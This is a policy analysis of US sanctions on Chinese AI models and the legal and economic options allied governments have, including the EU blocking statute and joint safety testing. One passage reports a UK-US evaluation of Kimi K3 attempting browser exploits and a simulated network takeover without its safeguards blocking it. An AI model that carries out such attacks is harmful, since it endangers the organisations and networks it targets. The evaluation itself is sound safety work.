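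The chairs also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks are good evidence that capable open weights are dangerous, but they do little to support restricting lawful users, because someone willing to hack a bank will not stop using a model when the US sanctions its maker.

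Washington and Beijing also cannot recall the copies that people already have. New sanctions could discourage Chinese laboratories from publishing their next models, and could keep some companies from adopting them. The chairs say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the machine maker would be left with an ageing copy, this time because China was withholding the update.

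## What allied governments can do

A firm obeys a foreign order when the expected punishment abroad (p × L) exceeds the value of the forbidden dealing plus the expected fine at home for obeying (B + q × F). An allied government that wants its firms to choose their own AI models can make obeying more expensive, or make American punishment less likely or less painful. The German machine maker starts with a 2% chance of losing €900 million in American sales, against €4 million a year saved by using a Chinese open-weight model.

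### Extending the blocking statute

The European Commission can extend the EU's blocking statute to AI measures without proposing a new law. The statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), lets the Commission add foreign laws to its annex if they apply outside the country that made them and harm European interests. The Commission adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote. Either has two months to object and can extend that period by four months. An objection in the Council needs a qualified majority, so a single government can't stop the change.

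The last amendment to the Council of the European Union's regulation took effect on 7 August 2018, only 91 days after President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear agreement. The Commission had adopted it on 6 June.

The annex can list only "laws, regulations or other legislative instruments". Bessent's threats against Chinese developers were none of these, so the Commission would have to wait for a sanctions order or regulation before listing anything.

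A listing would add the expected fine, q × F, to the cost of obeying, but Germany limits the fine to €500,000. Even if the machine maker were certain to pay the maximum, it should still drop the Chinese model if the chance of American punishment exceeded 0.5%, up from 0.44% without the fine. In the Iran cases, the statute helped more by letting courts order a company to keep serving a customer. Here nobody has an obvious reason to sue, because the model's developer has no contract with the machine maker and loses no revenue. If a bank refused to send a German company's payment to a Chinese laboratory for a hosted model, the company would have a better case against the bank.

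Britain kept its own version of the EU regulation after Brexit. Ministers can change the British list by regulations, which either House of Parliament can annul. Canada could issue an order under its 1985 Act, as it did over Cuba.

#### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The Commission has faced calls since 2025 to extend the statute to protect the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. The Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024, and in February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on the Court's officials. Americans may not provide services to anyone sanctioned under the order, and foreigners who do so risk secondary sanctions, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission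 President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026).

Slovenia asked the Commission to use the statute in June 2025, when the United States sanctioned four judges, one of them Slovenian (JURIST, *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions*, 2025). Spain made the same request, and Middle East Eye reports that the European Parliament passed resolutions in favour. *When dependencies are weaponized*, published by Volt Europa, a political party that wants the statute amended, reports that in February 2026 the Commission would say only that an amendment was "under consideration".

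On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. Three days later, several EU governments called for the use of the EU's blocking statute (Europa Press, *Varios países de la UE piden recurrir a un mecanismo europeo*, 2026). The chairs of five European Parliament bodies also called for it (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026). In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). According to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say on 4 December whether the Commission would use it, and one of the temporary US exemptions for business with the Court ends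 on 7 April 2027.

In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to act before the American licence expires. To allow for the two-month objection period, the Commission would have to adopt the change by about 7 February, unless the Parliament and the Council both agreed early not to object.

The Commission may be holding back because it hopes to negotiate. The EU's statement welcomed Washington's "readiness to discuss its concerns", according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026). But by October 2026 the Commission had hesitated for 16 months, so it probably also fears American retaliation or doubts that the statute would work.

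Duval (2026), in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, thinks the EU's blocking statute would work better than it did over Iran, because a caterer or electricity supplier in The Hague has much less to lose in the United States than a large bank. That is true, but a supplier with nothing to lose there needs assurance that it is allowed to serve the Court and that its own bank will not object, rather than the threat of a fine. The Court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels was leaving companies uncertain, according to Faggionato (2026), in *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*. The Commission has since published a notice meant to keep European suppliers working with the Court.

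The banks are harder to reassure. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU can't make companies put European law before access to American markets. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) proposes avoiding that choice by giving the Court an account at the European Central Bank, whose rules allow accounts for international organisations. Publicly owned banks with little American business could serve the Court's staff. Of these two options, only the public banks would help a company. A small one could pay a Chinese laboratory in euros, much as rural Chinese banks have handled payments for Russia.

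The sanctions also disrupted access to software and other services. *EU court ruling may limit reach of US sanctions* (Rubenfeld and Coyle, 2026) mentions a Canadian judge who lost access to credit cards and Amazon's voice assistant. According to the CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations, the Court lost access to essential communication tools and had to replace American services with European software. The blocking statute could not have prevented this on its own, because it binds companies incorporated in the EU, including an American software company's Irish subsidiary, but can't make the parent company keep servers running in the United States.

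The Commission is unlikely to act quickly to protect users of a Chinese AI model, since it has not used the statute to protect a court in Europe, even with the European Parliament and several governments in favour. It did act within a month over Iran in 2018, but it was then trying to save an agreement it had helped to negotiate.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has had a stronger law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, since December 2023. It lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. A major reason for the law was China's blocking of Lithuanian goods in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

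The procedure has several stages:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for up to four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this. The Council decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and has about two months.
3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute through talks.
4. If talks fail, the Commission can adopt counter-measures after a committee of national officials has voted on them.

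The counter-measures can include tariffs, limits on imports and services, exclusion from public contracts, restrictions on investment and the suspension of some intellectual property rights. The EU could, for example, bar American cloud companies from government contracts. Threatening this could reduce the chance that Washington punishes a European firm. The machine maker would keep the Chinese model if that chance fell from 2% to below 0.44%.

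A warning to companies might not meet the definition, however, because coercion has to interfere with the choices of the EU or a member state. A threat to shut German machines out of the American market unless Germany banned Chinese models would qualify. A threat to punish individual users would be harder to bring under the definition, though the Commission could argue that the United States was overriding Germany's decision to let them choose.

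The EU never used the instrument in its first two years, even during the 2025 tariff dispute with the United States. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland and President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. Financial markets had fallen and Denmark's allies had objected, so it is hard to tell how much the instrument contributed.

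Retaliation would also harm allied economies. European companies buy much of their cloud computing and most of their AI services from American suppliers, so limits on those services would hurt the buyers first. Tariffs or procurement bans would do less damage at home, but the United States could respond with its own tariffs.

### Lawsuits

If the United States barred imports of a German machine because its maker had used certain software in Stuttgart, an allied government could challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Stoll and colleagues considered WTO complaints among the most important responses to American sanctions, partly because a panel's reasoning can influence disputes under other treaties.

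The EU's WTO complaint over Cuba helped produce a settlement in 1997, but the threat of a complaint is weaker now. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can appeal anyway and leave the case unresolved. The United States did this after panels rejected its security argument for steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. China brought a case over American chip controls that same month, but allies have mostly preferred to negotiate.

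Germany also has a 1954 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States that lets either side take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Stoll and colleagues suggest that governments look at such treaties, though Germany's has an exception for essential security interests.

American courts can stop a measure much faster. According to Basel Peace Office (2025), a federal court in August 2025 permanently barred the government from enforcing penalties against two law professors, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, for helping people sanctioned over the International Criminal Court. The order covers only those two people, and only services such as training and analysis. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional right to free speech, so the machine maker could not simply bring the same claim. An American site that publishes model weights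 would be a better plaintiff.

Export controls are harder to challenge than sanctions because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review. A plaintiff has to argue, as Legion LegalTech did after the June shutdown, that the department exceeded its powers.

Lawsuits reduce p only if they succeed or make officials more cautious. Stoll and colleagues suggest that European governments coordinate companies' cases and consider covering the costs. This would cost little compared with a trade war, but a company would still have to risk its American business while it waits for a judgment.

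### Servers, computing and models at home

Allies can also make themselves less dependent on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for 2026, which differ enormously depending on what a government wants:

| What a government pays for | Rough cost |
| --- | --- |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
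| Domestic servers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion, plus 130 to 180 megawatts of power |
| Training a leading model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion per model |

Most allies could do the first three, but not train a leading model, because the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Matching an older model quickly gets cheaper, however. By 2026, a few million dollars was enough to reproduce a 2023 model whose original training had cost tens of millions. A government that only needs help with sorting alerts or reviewing code can therefore manage with a model well behind the best.

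Pooling resources helps allied governments with the largest investments. The EU's four or five planned "gigafactories" would together have up to 500,000 chips, slightly fewer than the roughly 550,000 in a single American data centre, Colossus 2. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's state company Humain plans to spend over $100 billion.

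A good domestic model reduces the damage if Washington withholds an American one, but it also reduces B, which makes it cheaper for users of a Chinese model to obey American threats. Suppose a European model reduced the Chinese model's advantage for the machine maker from €4 million to €500,000 a year. The company should then obey if the chance of punishment were above one in 1,800, compared with one in 225 before. The company would be much better off, but Washington would get its way even more easily.

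#### The chips

Most of this capacity runs on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The Center concludes that countries that build their own data centres to avoid American cloud companies mostly exchange one form of dependence on the United States for another.

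Washington can't switch off a chip in Munich as easily as a model running in Virginia, but it can refuse to license the next delivery. A national centre that has 10,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year would have only 6,000 useful ones left after two years without deliveries, while centres elsewhere would have bought newer chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access also shows that Washington is willing to regulate what owners do with chips they have already installed.

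Buying Huawei's chips instead would give China the leverage that the United States has now, and the buyer would risk penalties under the Ascend guidance. European chip designers would still need a factory such as TSMC's, which uses American machines.

An ally can at least prepare for the loss of a download site. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, because the availability of any particular open model now depends on policy. Storing a few terabytes costs almost nothing, but the stored model gradually becomes outdated.

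### Bargaining for access or exemption

An ally can ask the US government to promise not to cut off the ally's access to American models and, separately, not to punish its companies for using Chinese ones.

A promise of the first kind, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, would be most useful if it gave users notice. A 19-day shutdown of its American hosted model cost the Dutch power company €6 million. If 30 days' notice let the company avoid €5 million of that, the notice would save it as much in a shutdown as the spare model it might otherwise install.

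Washington could still break the promise in the emergency it was meant for. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby against another shutdown. But the June directive showed that the government can overrule them.

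The Gulf states have gone furthest with this kind of bargain. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for access to chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Other allies can offer something Washington needs. Park argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without help from the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines, chiefly Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A country with no such industry would do better to negotiate through the EU.

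The second promise, an exemption for users of Chinese models, could follow the arrangement by which the Netherlands and Japan kept control of their own machine exports. For example, Germany might ban Chinese models from power stations, hospitals and ministries, and Washington would exempt other German users. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter from the Little Tech Association, an American lobby group for start-ups, that suggests which uses to restrict. The group accepts stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in a rival country controls or operates remotely, but opposes such rules for published weights run domestically without foreign control or access to data.

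For the machine maker, this exemption would reduce p to almost zero and keep the €4 million saving. A German power company using a Chinese hosted model would have to replace it. China might also retaliate under its blocking laws.

### Complying on paper

A government can also pass the controls Washington wants and then do little to enforce them. Suppose Germany banned Chinese models in industry, inspected 1% of companies a year and fined offenders €1 million. A machine maker that used one would face an expected fine of €10,000 a year, so it would ignore the ban. This works only if Washington accepts the German law as sufficient and does not look for offenders itself.

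Governments don't announce that they are choosing not to enforce a law, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a lack of cases reflects tolerance, too few inspectors or real compliance. Allies have certainly left their own laws against complying with US sanctions unenforced. By 2025 Germany had fined nobody under the EU's blocking statute, and Canada did not prosecute Wal-Mart for pulling Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves.

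Allied governments could tolerate evasion of controls on models more easily than evasion of controls on chips, because the use of models is harder to detect. But the November rule on remote access provides for penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, and Washington could take the same approach to models. Lax enforcement would also destroy the trust that an exemption depends on, and companies that obeyed the controls would lose business to competitors that didn't.

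### What allies want

Not every ally wants to resist, but the EU and the Emirates both stressed their autonomy after the June shutdown. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Britain, Japan and South Korea have so far moved closer to Washington. All three signed technology agreements covering AI with the United States in autumn 2025 and were early signatories of Pax Silica. They are also hedging. Japan has one of the two largest publicly disclosed national AI programmes, and South Korea's government and companies arranged in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for domestic AI computing in 2024.

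Several allies had restricted a Chinese model before Washington made any threats. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, Australia and Canada barred its app from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful. These decisions concerned DeepSeek's hosted service, which sends users' data to China, so the same governments might not object to a company running the weights on its own servers.

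Allies may also have commercial reasons to favour restrictions. The French company Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, would probably gain customers if German companies stopped using Chinese ones. South Korea excluded Naver from its national model competition partly to keep the winner free of foreign components. A government that wants Chinese models out of its power stations might even welcome an American order, because it could blame the United States for the cost.

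Uncertainty about American policy gives allies a reason to wait before restricting their own companies. Park notes reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. If Japan restricted its companies to support American policy, American companies could return to the Chinese market a few months later.

### The first 90 days of a sanctions case

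Suppose that the US Treasury imposes blocking sanctions on the Chinese laboratory behind the machine maker's model. It gives companies 30 days to end existing business and warns that foreigners who keep using the laboratory's models may be giving it material support. The machine maker runs the model on its own servers in Stuttgart, and now also has a second copy on chips rented from an American cloud company. Judging by earlier cases, events might develop like this:

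| | Days 1 to 14 | Days 15 to 45 | Days 46 to 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine maker | Saves the weights and licence, and stops using the model for American customers' machines | Pauses the model everywhere and tests replacements | Adopts a replacement and keeps the old model in storage |
| Bank | Searches for payments to the laboratory and finds none | Asks the company whether it uses the model | Adds a sanctions clause to the company's next loan |
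| Cloud company | Removes the model from its catalogue | Tells customers to shut down their own copies | Waits for the Treasury to say whether published weights are covered |
| Brussels | Criticises the warning and asks Washington to explain it | Consults governments and perhaps adopts a change to the annex | Waits for the Parliament and the Council |

The machine maker stops using the model for 90 days because it expects to lose less money that way than by defying the controls. The pause costs it about €1 million in lost savings. If the chance of punishment is 2% a year, 90 days of defiance carry an expected loss of about €4.4 million.

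The bank has even less reason to take a risk. If it earns €2 million a year from the machine maker and €1 billion from business that needs dollars, it should drop the customer if keeping it creates more than a 0.2% chance of losing its dollar accounts. Since the company has sent the laboratory no money, the bank can protect itself more cheaply with a clause in the loan.

The cloud company is American, so the sanctions apply to it directly. It may not have to remove published weights, but it would probably take them down until the Treasury clarified the rules, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's code. A European cloud company could leave the model running, although it might hesitate if it was waiting for American chips.

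If the EU moved as fast as it did in 2018, the Commission would adopt the change to the annex on day 29, and the change would take effect on day 91. By then the machine maker would already have switched models. The company would have to report to the Commission that the sanctions had affected it, but it could say it was keeping the new model because the model worked, and a German prosecutor would find that hard to disprove. The Commission's inquiry under the Anti-Coercion Instrument would still be in its first stage, and the 60 days of compulsory talks at the WTO would have only just ended.

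The bank could ask the Commission for permission to obey the sanctions, but it might wait a long time. In January 2020, the securities company Clearstream blocked a sale ordered by a customer under American sanctions. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision*, the Commission allowed Clearstream in April 2023 and June 2024 to freeze assets of that customer.

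During those 90 days, the EU could help the machine maker most by getting the US Treasury to state publicly that a company does not provide material support by running model weights it already has. If the statement reduced the chance of punishment to 0.1%, the expected loss would be €900,000 a year, and the company could go back to the Chinese model. The US government would have some reason to agree, because its sanctions would still stop payments to the laboratory.

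## Common safety standards or separate AI systems

An allied government that wants its companies to choose their own AI models may still want every model to pass the same safety tests, because a dangerous model can do damage in any country. Foreign pressure could help countries agree on common tests or make agreement harder.

The argument that it helps has four premises:

1. People abroad need something that a leading state controls, such as its chips, its models or its customers.
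2. The leading state grants access only to those who meet a safety standard.
3. Allies would rather adopt the standard than lose access.
4. Once most large markets use the standard, developers find it cheaper to follow it everywhere.

The opposing argument is that pressure divides countries:

1. A government that has cut customers off once may do it again, so customers move to suppliers it can't reach.
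2. Governments whose companies use different suppliers share fewer test results, because they trust each other less or because export rules get in the way.
3. Without shared tests, no standard covers both groups.

The United States has hardly tried the approach in the first argument, because its conditions have mostly concerned China and chip security rather than how safely models behave. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Miller & Chevalier (2026), proposed exporting American AI and its standards to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", a condition that a country could meet without testing any models.

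### Who a restriction delays

Pressure also needs scarcity, and models are less scarce than chips. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer withholds a model and each excluded group looks for a substitute. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

e<sup>−λt</sup>

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal or distil a model, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, the attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance, so the restriction would hold back defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

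These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Commey also warns that the result does not make open release the better policy. Casual attackers rarely find substitutes, so a release would give them almost the full capability, and nobody can recall published weights. But most of an ally's companies are defenders in this model, so an ally has little reason to support a restriction that excludes them while a hostile intelligence service finds another route.

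### Huawei and the standards bodies

Telecoms provides the best evidence on whether pressure stops experts from working together. Companies meet in standards bodies to agree how their products will connect, which requires their engineers to share technical details. Huawei took part in over 400 such bodies when the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. After the listing, an American engineer who explained an unpublished design in front of a Huawei employee might have been exporting technology without a licence.

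*Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019) describes a letter from more than two dozen American standards groups that were unsure what dealings with Huawei were allowed. Some had suspended the company, and others had limited it to non-technical activities. The groups warned that standards work could move abroad and that excluded companies might start competing standards. The American National Standards Institute argued that open standards meetings were lawful, but asked the Commerce Department to confirm it.

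The department needed five years to repair the damage:

| Date | Change | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | A temporary licence allows work needed for 5G standards | Other standards |
| August 2019 | The department drops that provision as unnecessary and posts an opinion, which it later withdraws | Companies still can't tell what they may share |
| June 2020 | Companies may share low-level technology with Huawei in a standards organisation | Other companies on the Entity List |
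| September 2022 | The permission covers the whole list and adds some software and encryption | Separate restrictions on more than 400 listed companies |
| July 2024 | Export rules no longer apply to low-level technology shared for a published standard | More sensitive technology |

The 2020 rule helped less than the department had hoped. Most commenters said companies were still unsure what they could do when other listed companies were present, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). By 2024 the Bureau acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international bodies, and that some of these bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to meet (Federal Register (2024)). One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another commenter feared that excluded companies would not share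 the security flaws they found.

The commenters had a commercial interest in looser rules, but the Bureau itself concluded that its own controls had harmed national security. In *Who steps into the void?*, Chen provides independent evidence from 3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile phone standards. Chen tracked proposals from 67 other companies in 535 meetings and found that companies gained influence if they could replace one of the separated sides or pass information between them.

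So the second argument was right that pressure disrupts cooperation, but no rival 5G standard appeared. An analyst told the South China Morning Post in June 2020 that it was "too late and too expensive" for any country to develop its own. A phone that works on only one country's networks is worth much less, which gave everyone a reason to repair the rules. AI safety standards lack that protection against a split, because a model tested under Chinese rules doesn't have to connect to one tested under British rules. Two sets of tests could therefore coexist for years.

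The 2024 exemption may also fit AI safety badly because it requires a published standard. ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, have a joint committee on AI in which national delegations have equal votes, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Work there on how to report a test score would probably qualify for the exemption. Work on a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might not, because nobody would want to publish the details.

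### Spyware sellers

An agreement among many countries can fail if companies can operate from countries outside it. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added spyware to their lists. Each member issues its own licences. China and Israel are not members, and Israel has several leading spyware companies.

The Atlantic Council studied the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers regularly set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid controls at home. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used one to reach European customers. Staff moved to new companies when their old one attracted attention, and investment from several countries made it hard to tell who owned each company.

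The controls also hindered defenders. Security researchers complained that the 2013 wording could require a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. In 2017, the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

AI customers can move in much the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. American developers also have different rules on whom they serve, so a customer that one company turns away can try another. Google allows its services in Hong Kong if customers don't use them for distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access there.

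The comparison is weaker for developers. A spyware company can move a small team of engineers to Cyprus, but a laboratory that trains leading models needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A common standard for developers should therefore be easier to enforce than one for their customers.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American governments showed that allies could still test a rival's model together. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The American centre's page, CAISI (2026), describes two tests:

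- **ExploitBench.** The model tries to turn each of 41 browser flaws into a working attack, and the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps.
- **The Last Ones.** The model tries to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The best American models scored much higher. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

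The institutes, which had run the American models with some safeguards off, gave several other caveats. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Its overall score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. Completing it shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected company once it has access to the network, but doesn't show that it can attack a well-defended bank.

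CAISI published its own evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after the model's release in November 2025. Britain and the United States worked together on Kimi K3 and published their results two days after the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions on Chinese developers. The threat evidently did not stop the cooperation. But the two countries have unusually close intelligence ties, so their cooperation is little guide to whether countries such as France or Brazil would get the same access to American findings.

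Governments may find it harder to test American models together than Chinese ones. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed, so any government with enough chips can test them without asking the developer. To test a closed American model with its safeguards off, a government needs the developer's help. The June 2026 licence requirement for Fable and Mythos, as worded, would have covered Britain's institute, so in this case American controls were a greater obstacle to shared testing of American models than of Chinese ones.

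### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has come closest to what the first argument describes. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can also apply to a foreign company whose AI system produces results that people use in the EU. A company in Texas that uses AI to screen job applicants for a German employer may have to follow European rules.

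This is conditional market access, which is much easier to defend in law than secondary sanctions. A developer that stays out of the European market has no obligations under the Act, and the rules are the same whatever country a model comes from.

Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, and it can order a developer to withdraw a model.

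Most leading American developers cooperated. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025. Some Chinese developers have tried to avoid the European market through licence terms. Tencent, for example, released Hunyuan-Large in 2024 under a licence that excluded the EU. Under Commission guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU can become legally responsible for the model itself.

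Money probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. Suppose following the Act costs a laboratory €10 million a year. A laboratory that earns €200 million from European subscribers will comply. One that gives its weights away and earns €1 million in Europe has little reason to, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine if the laboratory had no property in the EU. Europeans could still download the weights from somewhere else.

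The Act therefore supports the first argument much more strongly for hosted models than for open ones. It's hard to tell how much the Act changed American developers' behaviour, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety policies before the code existed. Europe's conditions have also come under pressure from Washington. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Three months later, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but not its main duties for general-purpose models.

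### Four initiatives for international rules

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

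The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing the most capable models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers agreed to have ways of shutting down models under their control and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. But the text sets no deadlines, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting.

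These absences don't follow fixed blocs. In February 2025, China was among 58 signatories of an earlier Paris statement on open and ethical AI, while Britain and the United States stayed out, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). By November 2026, Britain had joined the French-led text, but China was missing and the United States had again stayed out.

Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The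 AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

China and the United States both belong to the G20, so Britain can put its proposal to both at once. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both countries. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law. This is risky because Britain could spend a year or more with neither if the talks fail.

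The United Nations has the widest membership. On 23 November 2026, its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Governments have no text to sign yet.

In July 2025, three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and technical standards. That September, the White House's Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

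| Initiative | Members | Duties | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and about ten companies | Common testing, published results, ways to shut models down, incident reports | No United States, China, Google or Meta |
| Manchester Compact | None yet; Britain will propose it to the G20 | Human control, disclosure, independent checks, protection against misuse | Depends on American and Chinese consent |
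| UN call | None yet; addressed to all countries | A framework within a year, with independent oversight | No agreed text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries under China's proposal | Shared technology and coordinated rules | No tests or risk limits for developers in the 2025 proposal |

The Paris and Manchester texts overlap so much that a government could support both without changing its policy. Either would be harder to combine with China's proposal, because that would let a country join a technology-sharing organisation without letting anyone inspect its laboratories.

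### Three outcomes

The same pressure could lead governments to align their standards, split into two blocs, or share tests but buy from different suppliers.

| | Aligned standards | Two blocs | Shared testing, separate supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions | China and the United States accept the same tests and exempt safety work from sanctions | The United States punishes users of Chinese models, China punishes those who obey, and governments make their companies choose | Governments agree on how to measure a model but not on who may sell or use it |
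| Signs | Leading developers from both countries sign the same binding text; regulators accept each other's results | Institutes stop publishing results on the other side's models; countries accept only their own side's certificates | More joint tests like that of Kimi K3; companies use models from both countries under the same local rules |

Aligned standards are more realistic than the current dispute suggests. China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The next year, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at a summit in Seoul. But eight months later Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List, and American engineers who want to discuss unpublished safety methods with the company now face the same questions about export rules that the telecoms engineers faced in 2019.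 An exemption for safety research would be a simple way to avoid another five years of such questions.

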